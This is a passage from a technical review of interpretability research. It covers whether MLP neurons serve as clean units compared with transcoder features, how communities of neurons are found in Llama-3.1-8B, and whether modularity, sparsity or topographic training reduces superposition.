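About nine in ten neuron features recur across seeds at every dictionary size. Among the other features, about 9% recur in the smallest dictionary and 1% in the largest. In one of the two training setups, many of these other features stay close to their random starting directions throughout training, which helps explain why they depend on the seed. However, about half of the recurring features in the largest dictionary, 11,500 in all, match no single neuron. Some of them may be real combinations of neurons.

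Neuron features also account for most of the transcoder's resemblance to the MLP's local behaviour. The researchers compared the Jacobians of the transcoder and the MLP, using a score that is 1 for a perfect match. The whole transcoder and its neuron features alone both scored about 0.3, while the other features scored 0.05. Since 0.3 is a low score, even the neuron features approximate the MLP only roughly.

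The share of neuron features depends on training as well as on the network. When Shabalin and Piotrowski started the encoder at neuron directions instead of random ones, the share of features with a reading direction close to a neuron's (cosine similarity above 0.5) rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss faster. A dictionary of neuron-like features is therefore one good solution, but training from random directions doesn't reliably find it.

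### What thresholded neurons miss

Shabalin and Piotrowski also replaced an MLP with its own strongest neurons, without any dictionary. At first, the output error was larger than the variance of the output itself, so they trained a single linear map to correct the output. The model's predictions were then closer to the original (measured by KL divergence) than with a transcoder, but the neurons still reproduced the layer's output much less accurately. The researchers infer that transcoders spend some of their capacity on details that hardly affect the model's predictions. The comparison somewhat favours neurons, because they trained the linear map partly to match the predictions, whereas transcoders normally learn to match the layer's output.

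Neurons are weakest at detecting very specific things. On 113 yes-or-no classification tasks, the best neurons did at least as well as the best transcoder features in every model. The exceptions were tasks that required recognising a two-word phrase, so the researchers collected 1,500 more phrases. Neurons scored well on these, with an average AUROC of 0.988. But the text that most strongly activated each selected unit contained the phrase for 75.6% of the transcoder features and almost none of the neurons. A neuron can evidently score well by responding to something that accompanies the phrase.

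Fine-grained concepts can also be spread over several neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", it activates three polysemantic neurons in layer 22 and no neuron dedicated to red. Transcoder features that combine two to four neurons do isolate the colour. In a graph of neurons, the computation for red would share its nodes with the other computations that use those three neurons.

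Neurons' meanings also look clearer when only strong activations are examined. Shabalin and Piotrowski tested whether a judge could tell apart the texts that activate different units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the texts came from each unit's strongest activations, but clearly worse when the texts were sampled from its full range of activations. Shabalin and Piotrowski also report that a neuron's broader activations form several coherent clusters.

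### Searching for communities of neurons

Arora and colleagues started from a task and looked for its neurons. Shilov and colleagues reversed this by looking for groups of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that matter on the same texts, and then working out what each group does. The search takes three steps:

1. For each of ten million prompts, estimate how much each neuron affects the model's top prediction, by multiplying its activation by the gradient of the prediction's log probability. Keep the five most influential neurons in each of the first 30 layers, which gives 150 neurons per prompt.
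2. Link two neurons if they appear together on more prompts than their individual frequencies would predict. The researchers require at least five shared prompts and a z-score of at least 8, meaning eight standard deviations above the expected count.
3. Split the graph with Leiden at six resolutions and keep groups of up to 128 neurons.

They set aside 17 "always on" neurons, which rank among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts. This avoids a problem in LIB's graphs, where shared input features such as position linked everything together.

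For another ten million prompts, they tested whether the groups do what the graph suggests. They chose a set of layers that the group spans, changed the neurons there at the last token of the prompt, and measured the shift in the predictions by KL divergence. A group explains a prompt only if it passes three tests:

- **Necessity.** Setting the group's neurons to zero shifts the predictions by at least 0.7.
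- **Sufficiency.** Setting all the other MLP neurons in these layers to zero, except the always-on neurons, shifts the predictions by at most 0.2.
- **Layer necessity.** Setting the group to zero as well shifts the predictions by at least 0.7. Without this condition, any group would seem sufficient in layers that don't matter.

One group of six neurons, each in a different layer, promotes words starting with a vowel after "an". On 8,000 random prompts ending in "an", removing the six shifted the predictions by a median of 4.99. Removing all of the 86,016 neurons in those layers except these six and four always-on neurons shifted the predictions by only 0.053. Without the six neurons, the model's top word after "Diagnostic services play an" changes from "essential" to "crucial".

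The six neurons can largely replace one another. Shilov and colleagues tested every subset of them on 100 prompts, setting all other neurons in these layers to zero except the always-on ones.

| Neurons kept from the group | Mean shift in predictions |
|---|---|
| All six | 0.06 |
| Any five | 0.06 to 0.07 |
| All but those in layers 5 and 14 | 0.65 |
| All but those in layers 5, 12 and 14 | 2.20 |
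| Only the one in layer 14 | 0.68 |
| None | 4.56 |

A researcher who ablated the neurons one at a time would conclude that none matters. But redundancy varies between groups. In a group that copies names from earlier in the text, removing one neuron raises the shift from 0.05 to 7.37.

Redundancy also affects how to interpret these communities. Lange and colleagues found that dropout creates clusters of near-copies, which score well on modularity even though their neurons do nearly the same thing. Shilov and colleagues likewise suspect that some communities repeatedly reinforce one or two directions across layers. Such a community is closer to a single variable spread over several neurons than to a module of interacting parts. Other communities may be circuits whose neurons perform successive steps, and the tests so far can't distinguish the two. The links in the graph can't either, because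 they show only that two neurons matter on the same prompts, not that one affects the other.

### How much do the communities cover?

At least one community explains at least one layer's contribution on 10.3% of the held-out prompts. Random groups do so on 3%, so chance could account for a substantial part of the successes. A single community explains at least four layers on 8.7% of prompts and at least 12 layers on 3.3%. Even in these cases, the community may not explain the whole prediction.

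Most of the communities do simple jobs. Shilov and colleagues used a language model to classify the communities found at one resolution by function, so the labels are rough. It classed 42.3% as completing common phrases such as "make up" and 19.5% as suppressing particular words. Only 2.9% handle grammar, but they account for 15.3% of the prompts that the classified communities explain. Another 3.7% do retrieval or computation, and they account for 2.9% of those prompts. One of these is a group of eight neurons that handles addition.

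The search has several limitations, so the remaining 89.7% of prompts are not evidence that neurons are the wrong unit there. It examines only the last token, so it misses computations that begin at earlier tokens. At each resolution, it puts each neuron in a single community, even if the neuron takes part in several computations. Its results also depend on the choice of texts. Coverage at a single resolution never exceeded 5.7%, and combining the six nearly doubled it, so a better search might find more, though how much more is unknown.

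### Do related tasks use the same neurons?

The communities mostly reveal small, specific groups, but *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* provides evidence for much broader divisions. Among its 46 tasks, those in the same domain, such as formal reasoning, shared far more of their most important neurons than those in different domains. When Han and colleagues clustered the tasks by shared neurons, without using the domain labels, the clusters mostly matched the four domains. The adjusted Rand index was 0.78, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is identical groupings.

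The effects of removing a task's top neurons also differ between domains.

| Domain of the removed neurons | Accuracy lost on other tasks in the domain | Accuracy lost on tasks in other domains |
|---|---|---|
| Language | 20.4 points | Under 0.5 points |
| Formal reasoning | 32.0 points | 3.0 points |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 points | 4.1 points |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 points | 2.0 points |

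The neurons for the four domains mostly sit in the same middle and late layers, but the domains share few neurons there, so grouping whole layers or MLP blocks would miss this division. Only the language neurons are also common in early layers. The pattern held when the researchers changed the cutoff for important neurons from the top 0.1% to values between 0.05% and 5%.

The neuron circuits of Li and Subramani vary from example to example. In the median case, only 3.9% of a circuit's neurons recur in at least half of the task's examples. Much of the apparent conflict with Arora and colleagues' small, stable circuits comes from how the two groups define a circuit. Li and Subramani included the top 10% of neurons for every example, which is 23,000 to 35,000 neurons in models with 229,376 to 350,208. The recurring 3.9% is roughly 900 to 1,400 neurons, several times as many as in Arora and colleagues'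 whole circuit for subject-verb agreement.

The recurring neurons also matter, because removing them reduced accuracy more than removing random neurons did, by about half of the models' original accuracy. A task's circuit therefore seems better described as a core of useful neurons surrounded by many that change with the example. Even the core varies, since less than 2% of a circuit recurs in at least three-quarters of the examples and almost none recurs in 85% of them.

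SAE feature circuits vary between examples nearly as much as neuron circuits do, and they are no more specific to their tasks. In Gemma-2-2B, removing a task's own feature circuit reduced accuracy by an additional 28.3% of its original value compared with removing another task's circuit. The difference for neuron circuits was 29.7%. The variation between examples may therefore come from the attribution method or the model rather than from superposition in the neurons.

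### Are neurons already clean?

Cammarata, a researcher at Goodfire, where Shilov and colleagues did their work, makes a more general claim in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an informal essay from October 2026. The essay estimates that about 90% of the signed neurons in Qwen3-32B have one main job and another 7% have two related jobs. Cammarata cannot yet explain the remaining 2% to 4%.

Cammarata argues that most apparent polysemanticity comes from "recursive generalization", in which a neuron develops offshoots during training. For example, a neuron that detected "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron might think it mixed unrelated features. If superposition were the cause, unrelated features could share a neuron as long as they rarely interfered.

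The essay presents its view as a working hypothesis, and its estimates come from preliminary audits. They depend on what counts as one job and on how weak an activation must be to be ignored. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* describes three ways neurons can be polysemantic without superposition, so evidence against superposition is not by itself evidence that a neuron has one job.

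Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, tested the idea on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer of such a model has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. Setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' activations to zero raised the loss by 2.9%. The researchers then traced the circuits that each neuron takes part in and clustered them by function. Most neurons had a single function or one far more important than the rest.

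They also had AI agents write a description of each neuron. Given only the description, another model could tell text that activates the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy, though random text is an easy comparison. In a harder test, they removed the neuron and simulated its strong activations from the description. This reversed 73% of the damage from the removal that such a simulation could reverse.

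A neuron can also fire on varied inputs but have a consistent output. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, describe a neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that fires for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. Both times it adds "John" to the residual stream. In the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. They also found that a neuron's output keeps roughly the same meaning when they move it to most other layers, which would make it easier to compare neurons across layers. In *Part 2*, neurons steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, but usually detected harmful text less well than trained classifiers.

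Neurons can be easy to interpret without forming clean modules. The "John" neuron is easy to understand, but it takes part in one computation about software and another about the Bible. Any method that assigns each neuron to one group has to separate it from one of those computations.

In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) questioned how general these findings are by measuring how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss within the same 2.9%. Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. In the Gemma 3 family, the share falls from 37.9% to 21.5% between the smallest and largest models, while the number rises from about 14,000 to 286,000. For the largest model, a graph of one token's computation would thus have hundreds of thousands of nodes, even after removing the weak activations. Tigges and colleagues also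 left intact an expert in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B that is active on every token. With that expert included, the model needs 12% of its active neurons.

The router may also explain some of the apparent clarity. In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that neurons looked selective on the tokens the router sends them. They looked almost as selective when the same tokens were sorted with k-means. If the router has already grouped similar tokens, its experts' neurons have fewer unrelated inputs to respond to. This check has not yet been run on the Qwen model.

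testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, asks whether the results hold for unusual text, such as nonsense, jailbreaks and patterns that a model has to learn from the prompt. A neuron's description may predict its behaviour on ordinary text and fail where researchers most need it, on inputs that produce unexpected behaviour.

### Superposition outside the MLP neurons

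These claims all concern MLP neurons, not the residual stream. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 MLP neurons writing to a residual stream of 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension. If most neurons have one clear function and most are not copies of one another, their output directions must overlap heavily. Neurons with one clear function therefore make superposition in the stream more likely.

This supports the LIB paper's explanation for its null result. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has dimensions. LIB has at most one node per dimension, so it would have had to combine several neurons in one node even if every neuron were a perfect unit.

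Using neurons as nodes avoids that limit, but links calculated from the weights alone would still include interference weights. RelP avoids some of these because it measures effects on real inputs, but its graph changes with each input.

Early layers also remain difficult because they contain few neuron features. Shabalin and Piotrowski suspect that neurons in these layers are more polysemantic, though the number of neuron features there also depends on how the transcoder is trained.

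Finally, neuron circuits leave out attention heads, which some tasks mainly depend on. Li and Subramani included a task in which the model has to identify which of two named people receives something. Removing the neuron circuit for this task did not change the models' accuracy, although removing the circuits for the other tasks did. Earlier work had traced this behaviour in GPT-2 Small to a circuit made only of attention heads, and an analysis of neurons could not find such a module, however clean the neurons were.

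## Does training for modularity reduce superposition?

Researchers can also train a network to divide into modules along its neurons, so that they don't have to search for better coordinates. But if superposition survived inside the modules, they would not be much easier to interpret than the whole network, despite being smaller. Studies of such training have measured modularity and circuit size far more often than superposition.

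### Modules can still contain superposition

Suppose a layer of four neurons represents six features. Neurons 1 and 2 represent features 1 to 3 in directions 120 degrees apart, and neurons 3 and 4 represent features 4 to 6 in the same way. No weight links a feature to the other pair of neurons, so the layer is perfectly modular, yet each pair represents three features in two dimensions. A penalty on weights between the pairs would already be zero, so it would not reduce this superposition.

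A network can also avoid superposition without being modular. If four neurons each represent a different feature and every neuron in the next layer takes input from all four, the features don't share neurons, but the network doesn't split into independent parts.

Grouping limits where features can go. Golechha, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) argue this in *Studying Cross-cluster Modularity in Neural Networks*, using the Johnson-Lindenstrauss lemma. The lemma implies that n dimensions have room for about e^(ε²n/8) nearly perpendicular directions, where ε is the tolerated error. With a generous ε of 0.5, a layer of 1,024 neurons fits about 8 × 10¹³ directions. If the layer splits into four groups of 256 and every feature stays within one group, the number falls to about 12,000.

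That is an enormous reduction, but it still leaves almost 12 directions for each neuron. The lemma also concerns the number of directions available, not the number of features a network uses. If two groups both need a feature, each has to store its own copy, so grouping could even increase superposition.

### A penalty on weights between groups

Golechha and colleagues divide the input neurons and the output neurons of a weight matrix W into k groups each, and pair the groups up. Their clusterability measure is the share of squared weight that stays within a pair:

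C = (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over pairs i, j in the same group) / (sum of Wᵢⱼ² over all pairs)

C is 1 if no weight crosses between groups, and about 1/k if the groups are random and equal in size. Squaring makes large crossing weights count for more. During training, the network minimises

L = L_CE − λC

where L_CE is the usual prediction loss and λ sets the strength of the pressure towards modularity.

Golechha and colleagues first measured C in networks trained without the clusterability term, using a version of spectral clustering that works on one matrix at a time. In a small image classifier trained on CIFAR-10, splitting the neurons into two groups gave a C of only 0.6, and using more groups gave lower values. They call such clusters enmeshed. Linking neurons by the similarity of their gradients instead of by their weights helped a little. The table gives their figures for Pythia-70M, a small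 language model, before and after two epochs of further training with the clusterability term.

| Groups | Chance | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.98 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.97 |
| 8 | 0.13 | 0.12 | 0.95 |

The low scores before training may be partly due to the method. The published algorithm runs k-means separately on the input and output neurons and has no step that matches the two sets of groups. Mismatched groups would score near chance in any network. Still, the low scores are consistent with the small gaps that Filan and colleagues found between trained networks and shuffled ones.

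Golechha and colleagues skipped clustering for the trained models because its advantage disappeared during training. Instead, they divided each layer into four equal blocks of neighbouring neurons and let the network adapt to them.

Like n-cut, C changes when we rescale neurons. Suppose a ReLU neuron has outgoing weights of 3 to its own group and 1 to the other, and a second neuron has 1 to its own group and 3 to the other. C is then 10/20, or 0.5. If we divide the second neuron's outgoing weights by 10 and multiply its incoming weights by 10 to compensate, C rises to 0.89. The clusterability loss doesn't correct for this, unlike the penalty that Filan and colleagues used. The problem shrinks as C approaches 1, because then hardly any weight crosses between groups, however the neurons are scaled.

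### Smaller circuits without more specialisation

The penalty was effective at changing the wiring. A one-layer transformer trained with it learned modular addition perfectly with every component completely clusterable, and its embeddings showed the same waves as those of ordinary networks.

Golechha and colleagues then tested whether the modules had distinct functions by switching off either one module at a time or all modules but one. In the CIFAR-10 classifier, one module was both necessary and sufficient for recognising trucks. But an ordinary network cut into the same blocks specialised just as much. In a 1-billion-parameter Gemma model fine-tuned on chemistry questions, neither the modular nor the ordinary version showed much specialisation, and the modular version performed worse.

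The GPT-2 results are hard to interpret. According to the main text, only one or two modules can answer most examples alone in the modular model, compared with three or four in the ordinary one. An appendix gives nearly the opposite account of the same experiment, in which three modules of the modular model can often answer alone and the ordinary model more often needs several together. In another test, no single module of the modular GPT-2 could handle about 80% of the examples.

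The evidence on circuit size is clearer. For each CIFAR-10 class, the researchers removed the connections that did not help recognise it. The remaining circuits had 61% more parameters in the ordinary network than in the modular one. They argue that the penalty cannot have caused this difference just by deleting weights, because it covers only 1,024 of the 271,424 parameters. A 64-by-64 matrix split into four groups actually has 3,072 weights between groups, but that is still only 1.1% of the network, so the argument holds.

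They conclude that modularity does not reduce performance on the tasks they studied, although their Gemma result is an exception. Other researchers later found that the clusterability loss lowered accuracy by about one point on 100 ImageNet classes. On CIFAR-100, a network trained with the loss scored 49.0% and an ordinary network scored 47.8%, a difference within the noise.

Golechha and colleagues did not measure superposition in any of these models. They suggest training sparse autoencoders on modular networks as future work.

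### How sparse must the links be?

The lack of specialisation might mean that the modules were still too well connected. Béna and Goodman, in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, tested this on their task with two digits, using two modules of 100 neurons each. They varied p, the fraction of possible links between the modules, and measured specialisation in three ways:

- They passed each module's output through a bottleneck of five neurons and retrained only the final weights to name one of the digits.
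- They searched for the 5% of the network's weights that best recognised one digit, and counted how many lay in each module.
- They measured how similar a module's activity was across inputs that shared one digit but differed in the other.

For each measure, they compared a module's score on its own digit with its score on the other module's digit. With the bottleneck and activity measures, specialisation began to rise only when p was below 1%, or 100 links in each direction. With the weight search, it rose substantially once p was below about 11%.

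We can compare this roughly with the clusterability figures. If all weights were equal, two modules with a fraction p of their cross-links would have a clusterability of 1/(1 + p), so 1% corresponds to 0.99. Pythia's 0.98 with two groups corresponds to about 1.7%, just outside the range in which all three measures showed specialisation. The networks are very different, so the comparison is only suggestive. Golechha and colleagues also penalised only the MLP matrices in the language models, so attention heads could still mix the groups.

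Béna and Goodman did not measure superposition either. Their activity measure could show that a module ignores the other digit, but not how many features share its neurons.

### Competition between modules

Training can also change how a network uses its modules without changing its wiring. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* describes a method that divides a layer into blocks of neurons and, for each image, keeps only the block with the longest activation vector and sets the others to zero. The classification loss therefore trains only the winning block on that image, which pushes the blocks to compete for images.

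A second loss keeps the competition balanced. The method turns the lengths of the blocks' activation vectors into probabilities q, and adds

L_route = (average entropy of q over images) − (entropy of the average q)

Entropy is zero if one block has all the probability and highest if all blocks have an equal share. Suppose there are two blocks and two images. If the first image goes entirely to block 1 and the second entirely to block 2, L_route is 0 − 0.69 = −0.69. If both images go to block 1, or if each is split evenly between the blocks, L_route is 0. The loss, which doesn't use the class labels, is therefore lowest when each image goes clearly to one block and different images go to different blocks.

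The researchers tested the method on 100 ImageNet classes, with four modules in one layer of a small convolutional network. They also let the modules compete for width, so one could gain neurons at the others' expense. They measured specialisation as the mutual information between an image's class and its winning module, which is at most 1.39 with four modules.

| Training | Accuracy | Mutual information |
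|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 58.8% | 0.04 |
| Clusterability loss | 57.7% | 0.05 |
| Sparse competition | 57.8% | 0.65 |

Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, shared a module about three times as often as expected by chance. In separate training runs with more modules (8 and 16), the new modules tended to subdivide the old categories.

The mutual information is partly a result of the method, since L_route directly rewards a strong link between images and modules. Ablation is a better test, and it gave mixed results. Removing a module in the trained layer lowered accuracy by 22.4 points on the classes that mostly used it and by 11.4 points on the others. That gap of 11.0 points is almost the same as the 10.6 points in an ordinary network. In the next layer, competition gave a gap of 18.2 points, compared with 6.8 in an ordinary network. Training with the clusterability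 loss gave gaps of 21.9 points in the trained layer and 13.9 in the next, but one or two modules accounted for most classes, which makes the comparison difficult.

*Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* does not measure superposition in its main experiments. Setting the losing blocks to zero stops their features from interfering with the winner's. But with four equal blocks in a layer of 512 neurons, each image can use only 128 neurons. If the image needs as many features as before, those features have to share fewer dimensions, which could increase superposition inside the winning block.

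### Neurons arranged in space

Some methods give each neuron a position. Brain-inspired modular training, which Liu, Gan and Tegmark introduced in 2023, penalizes long connections more than short ones, so neurons that work together end up near each other. It also swaps neurons between positions to shorten their connections. Golechha and colleagues point out that this search takes a lot of compute, so it runs only at intervals during training. Liu, Gan and Tegmark's evidence consisted largely of pictures of small networks with visible modules. They did not measure superposition, and a penalty on length does not limit how many features a group of nearby neurons represents.

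Topographic training instead makes neighbours similar. It places neurons on a grid and adds the penalty

α · sum over neighbouring neurons i, j of ‖wᵢ − wⱼ‖²

where wᵢ is the vector of neuron i's weights. Ranka, Pandere and D'souza (2026), in *Topographic Training Concentrates Causal Circuits Without Improving Neuron Monosemanticity*, checked whether this makes a vision transformer easier to interpret. They trained the model on 100 ImageNet classes, with α set to 0, 0.1 or 1, and applied the penalty to the output weights of its attention blocks.

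To test for concentrated circuits, they took the 16 neurons that responded most strongly to a class and copied their activations from an image of that class into an image of another class. They then divided the change in the first class's score by the change from copying 16 random neurons. This ratio rose from 1.68 without the penalty to 2.27 with α = 0.1 and 2.79 with α = 1. In a smaller, four-layer transformer, it never exceeded 1.42.

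The result shows that a few neurons account for more of the effect, which is a weaker property than modularity. Nobody tested whether these neurons work independently of the rest. They were barely clustered on the grid, with an average distance of 9.9 between them, compared with 10.6 for random neurons. Because the penalty gives neighbours similar weights, some of them may be near-copies that push the output in the same direction.

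Individual neurons did not become more selective. Ranka and colleagues scored each neuron from 0 (responds equally to every class) to 1 (responds to only one class). The average score was 0.234 without the penalty and 0.236 with α = 1. This score would miss neurons that specialise in something other than a class, such as a texture.

They estimated superposition by training a sparse autoencoder on one layer and counting the features active on each token. With α = 1, the count fell from 1,274 to 1,134 and accuracy fell from 61.2% to 59.6%. They caution that accuracy alone explains 72% of the variation in the count across their nine models, so the less accurate model may just represent less.

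There are two further reasons to doubt this measure. First, the paper describes an autoencoder that keeps only the 32 strongest of its 2,048 features, so it cannot have more than a thousand active at once. If it did use that many, its description would not be sparse. Second, fewer active features need not mean less crowding. The number of dimensions needed to explain 95% of the variance also fell, from 167 to 142, so the number of active features per dimension rose slightly, from 7.6 to 8.0.

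### Sparse weights

The largest reductions in circuit size come from training that removes most connections without assigning neurons to groups. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero. They increased the fraction of zeros gradually over the first half of training, leaving about one weight in 1,000 nonzero in the sparsest models. They also kept only a quarter of the activations at each point in the network.

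They wrote 20 simple tasks, such as deciding whether to close a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of parts, or circuit, that could still do it when every other part was fixed at its average activation. These circuits had about one-sixteenth as many connections as equally accurate circuits from a dense model with a similar training loss. Removing a circuit from the intact model also badly damaged the model's performance on that task.

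The circuit for closing strings uses two neurons and one attention head. One neuron detects a quotation mark, the other distinguishes single from double, and the head copies the type of quotation mark to the end of the string. Another circuit measures how deeply lists are nested by averaging a signal for opening brackets over the preceding text. The researchers predicted from this that a very long list would dilute the signal and cause a mistake. Long lists did cause mistakes, including in dense models of similar ability.

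These circuits are not necessarily modules. The main parts of the circuit for closing strings have 41 connections to the rest of the network, of which the circuit uses only 9. The parts of the bracket circuit have 283 such connections, not counting 1,217 from parts that Gao and colleagues left out of their description. They did not divide their networks into groups or compute a modularity score.

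Gao and colleagues did not measure superposition directly either. The kurtosis of the residual stream's activations was higher in sparser models, as one would expect if fewer features shared each coordinate. But Adam also raises kurtosis, so higher kurtosis is not specific to reduced superposition. On ordinary training text, some of the circuit parts they checked had a single meaning and others did not. In circuits for harder tasks, concepts were still spread over several parts that also did other things, though much less than in dense models. They suggest that a little superposition may be useful to a network, or that much wider sparse models might remove it.

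Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested single weights instead of circuits. For each weight, they found the places in a text where removing it changed the model's predictions most, and had a language model write a rule describing those places. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied. The rule passed if this undid at least 75% of the change and restoring the weight everywhere else undid at most 25%. On repeated tests with new text, 15.0% of the nonzero weights in OpenAI's sparse model passed reliably. The figure was 9.6% in a sparse model trained on simple stories, but only 1.5% in a dense model of the same design and 0.4% in Pythia-70M. Sparse training makes weights much easier to describe, though most nonzero weights still have no reliable short description.

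The small circuits may also be partly a product of the search. *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a LessWrong post, replicates the main results on models trained on simple stories, with tasks such as matching a pronoun to a name. It gives four lines of evidence that the search can produce circuits that do not reflect how the model works.

The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of the same ability, both to train and to run. At a fixed size, making a model sparser gave smaller circuits but a worse training loss. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improved both. But Gao and colleagues could not keep circuits simple beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still listed scaling as an open challenge in November 2026.

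Because sparse models take more compute, Gao and colleagues also trained one alongside an existing dense model, with learned maps that translate activations between the two. When they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated that change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A similar change on a second task had a smaller effect. This method might let researchers use a sparse model to explain a dense one without deploying the sparse model.

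### Sparse activity

*Sparse Transformer* (Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina, 2026) made neurons easier to interpret without any pressure on connections. It trained small transformers on children's stories and let only the 8 most active of the 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer pass on a signal. A language model described neurons from the text that activated them most, then used the descriptions to predict which new texts would activate them. Its predictions were right 87% of the time for the sparse model, compared with 61% for a dense model with the same loss and 67% for a dense model of the same width; guessing would be right 50% of the time. For 14 of 15 prompts, at most 50 neurons were enough to reproduce the sparse model's prediction, and the median was 12.

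To measure what happens when a network has fewer neurons, they then trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate one of the sparse layers. A typical dense neuron drew 80% of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons, often with unrelated meanings. This is the most direct measurement of superposition in any of these studies, because the sparse neurons provide a known set of features to compare with.

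The sparse model avoids much of this mixing by having more neurons. It is eight times as wide as the dense model with the same loss. Superposition is still likely in its residual stream, because each layer's 8,192 neurons write to only 256 dimensions. Korznikov and colleagues did not test whether the neurons form modules.

### What training achieved, and at what cost

| Training | Modularity | Circuit size | Superposition | Cost |
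|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clusterability loss | Almost all weight within groups, no added specialisation | About 38% smaller on CIFAR-10 | Not measured | 0 to 1 point of accuracy in image classifiers, worse results in Gemma |
| Sparse competition | Modules linked to classes, mixed results under ablation | Not measured | Not measured | About 1 point |
| Topographic | Not tested | Effects more concentrated, size not measured | Uncertain fall in an indirect measure | 1.6 points |
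| Sparse weights | Not measured | About 16 times smaller | Indirect signs of a reduction | 100 to 1,000 times the compute |
| Sparse activity | Not measured | Median of 12 neurons | Much clearer MLP neurons | 8 times the width |

The evidence for modularity is strongest for wiring, which a simple penalty can change in small networks with little loss of performance. Making modules specialise takes either nearly complete separation or a rule that forces them to work alone. Circuits also became smaller, but we can't rank the methods by how much, because some studies count parameters and others count connections or neurons.

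No study has shown that a penalty on links between groups reduces superposition. The clearest gains came from sparse weights and sparse activity, and both methods used many more neurons than a dense model of the same ability would need. Researchers could test the penalty directly on a network whose features are known, such as the toy networks of Elhage and colleagues. They could train it with and without the clusterability loss, match the two versions for accuracy, and count how many features each represents per neuron.
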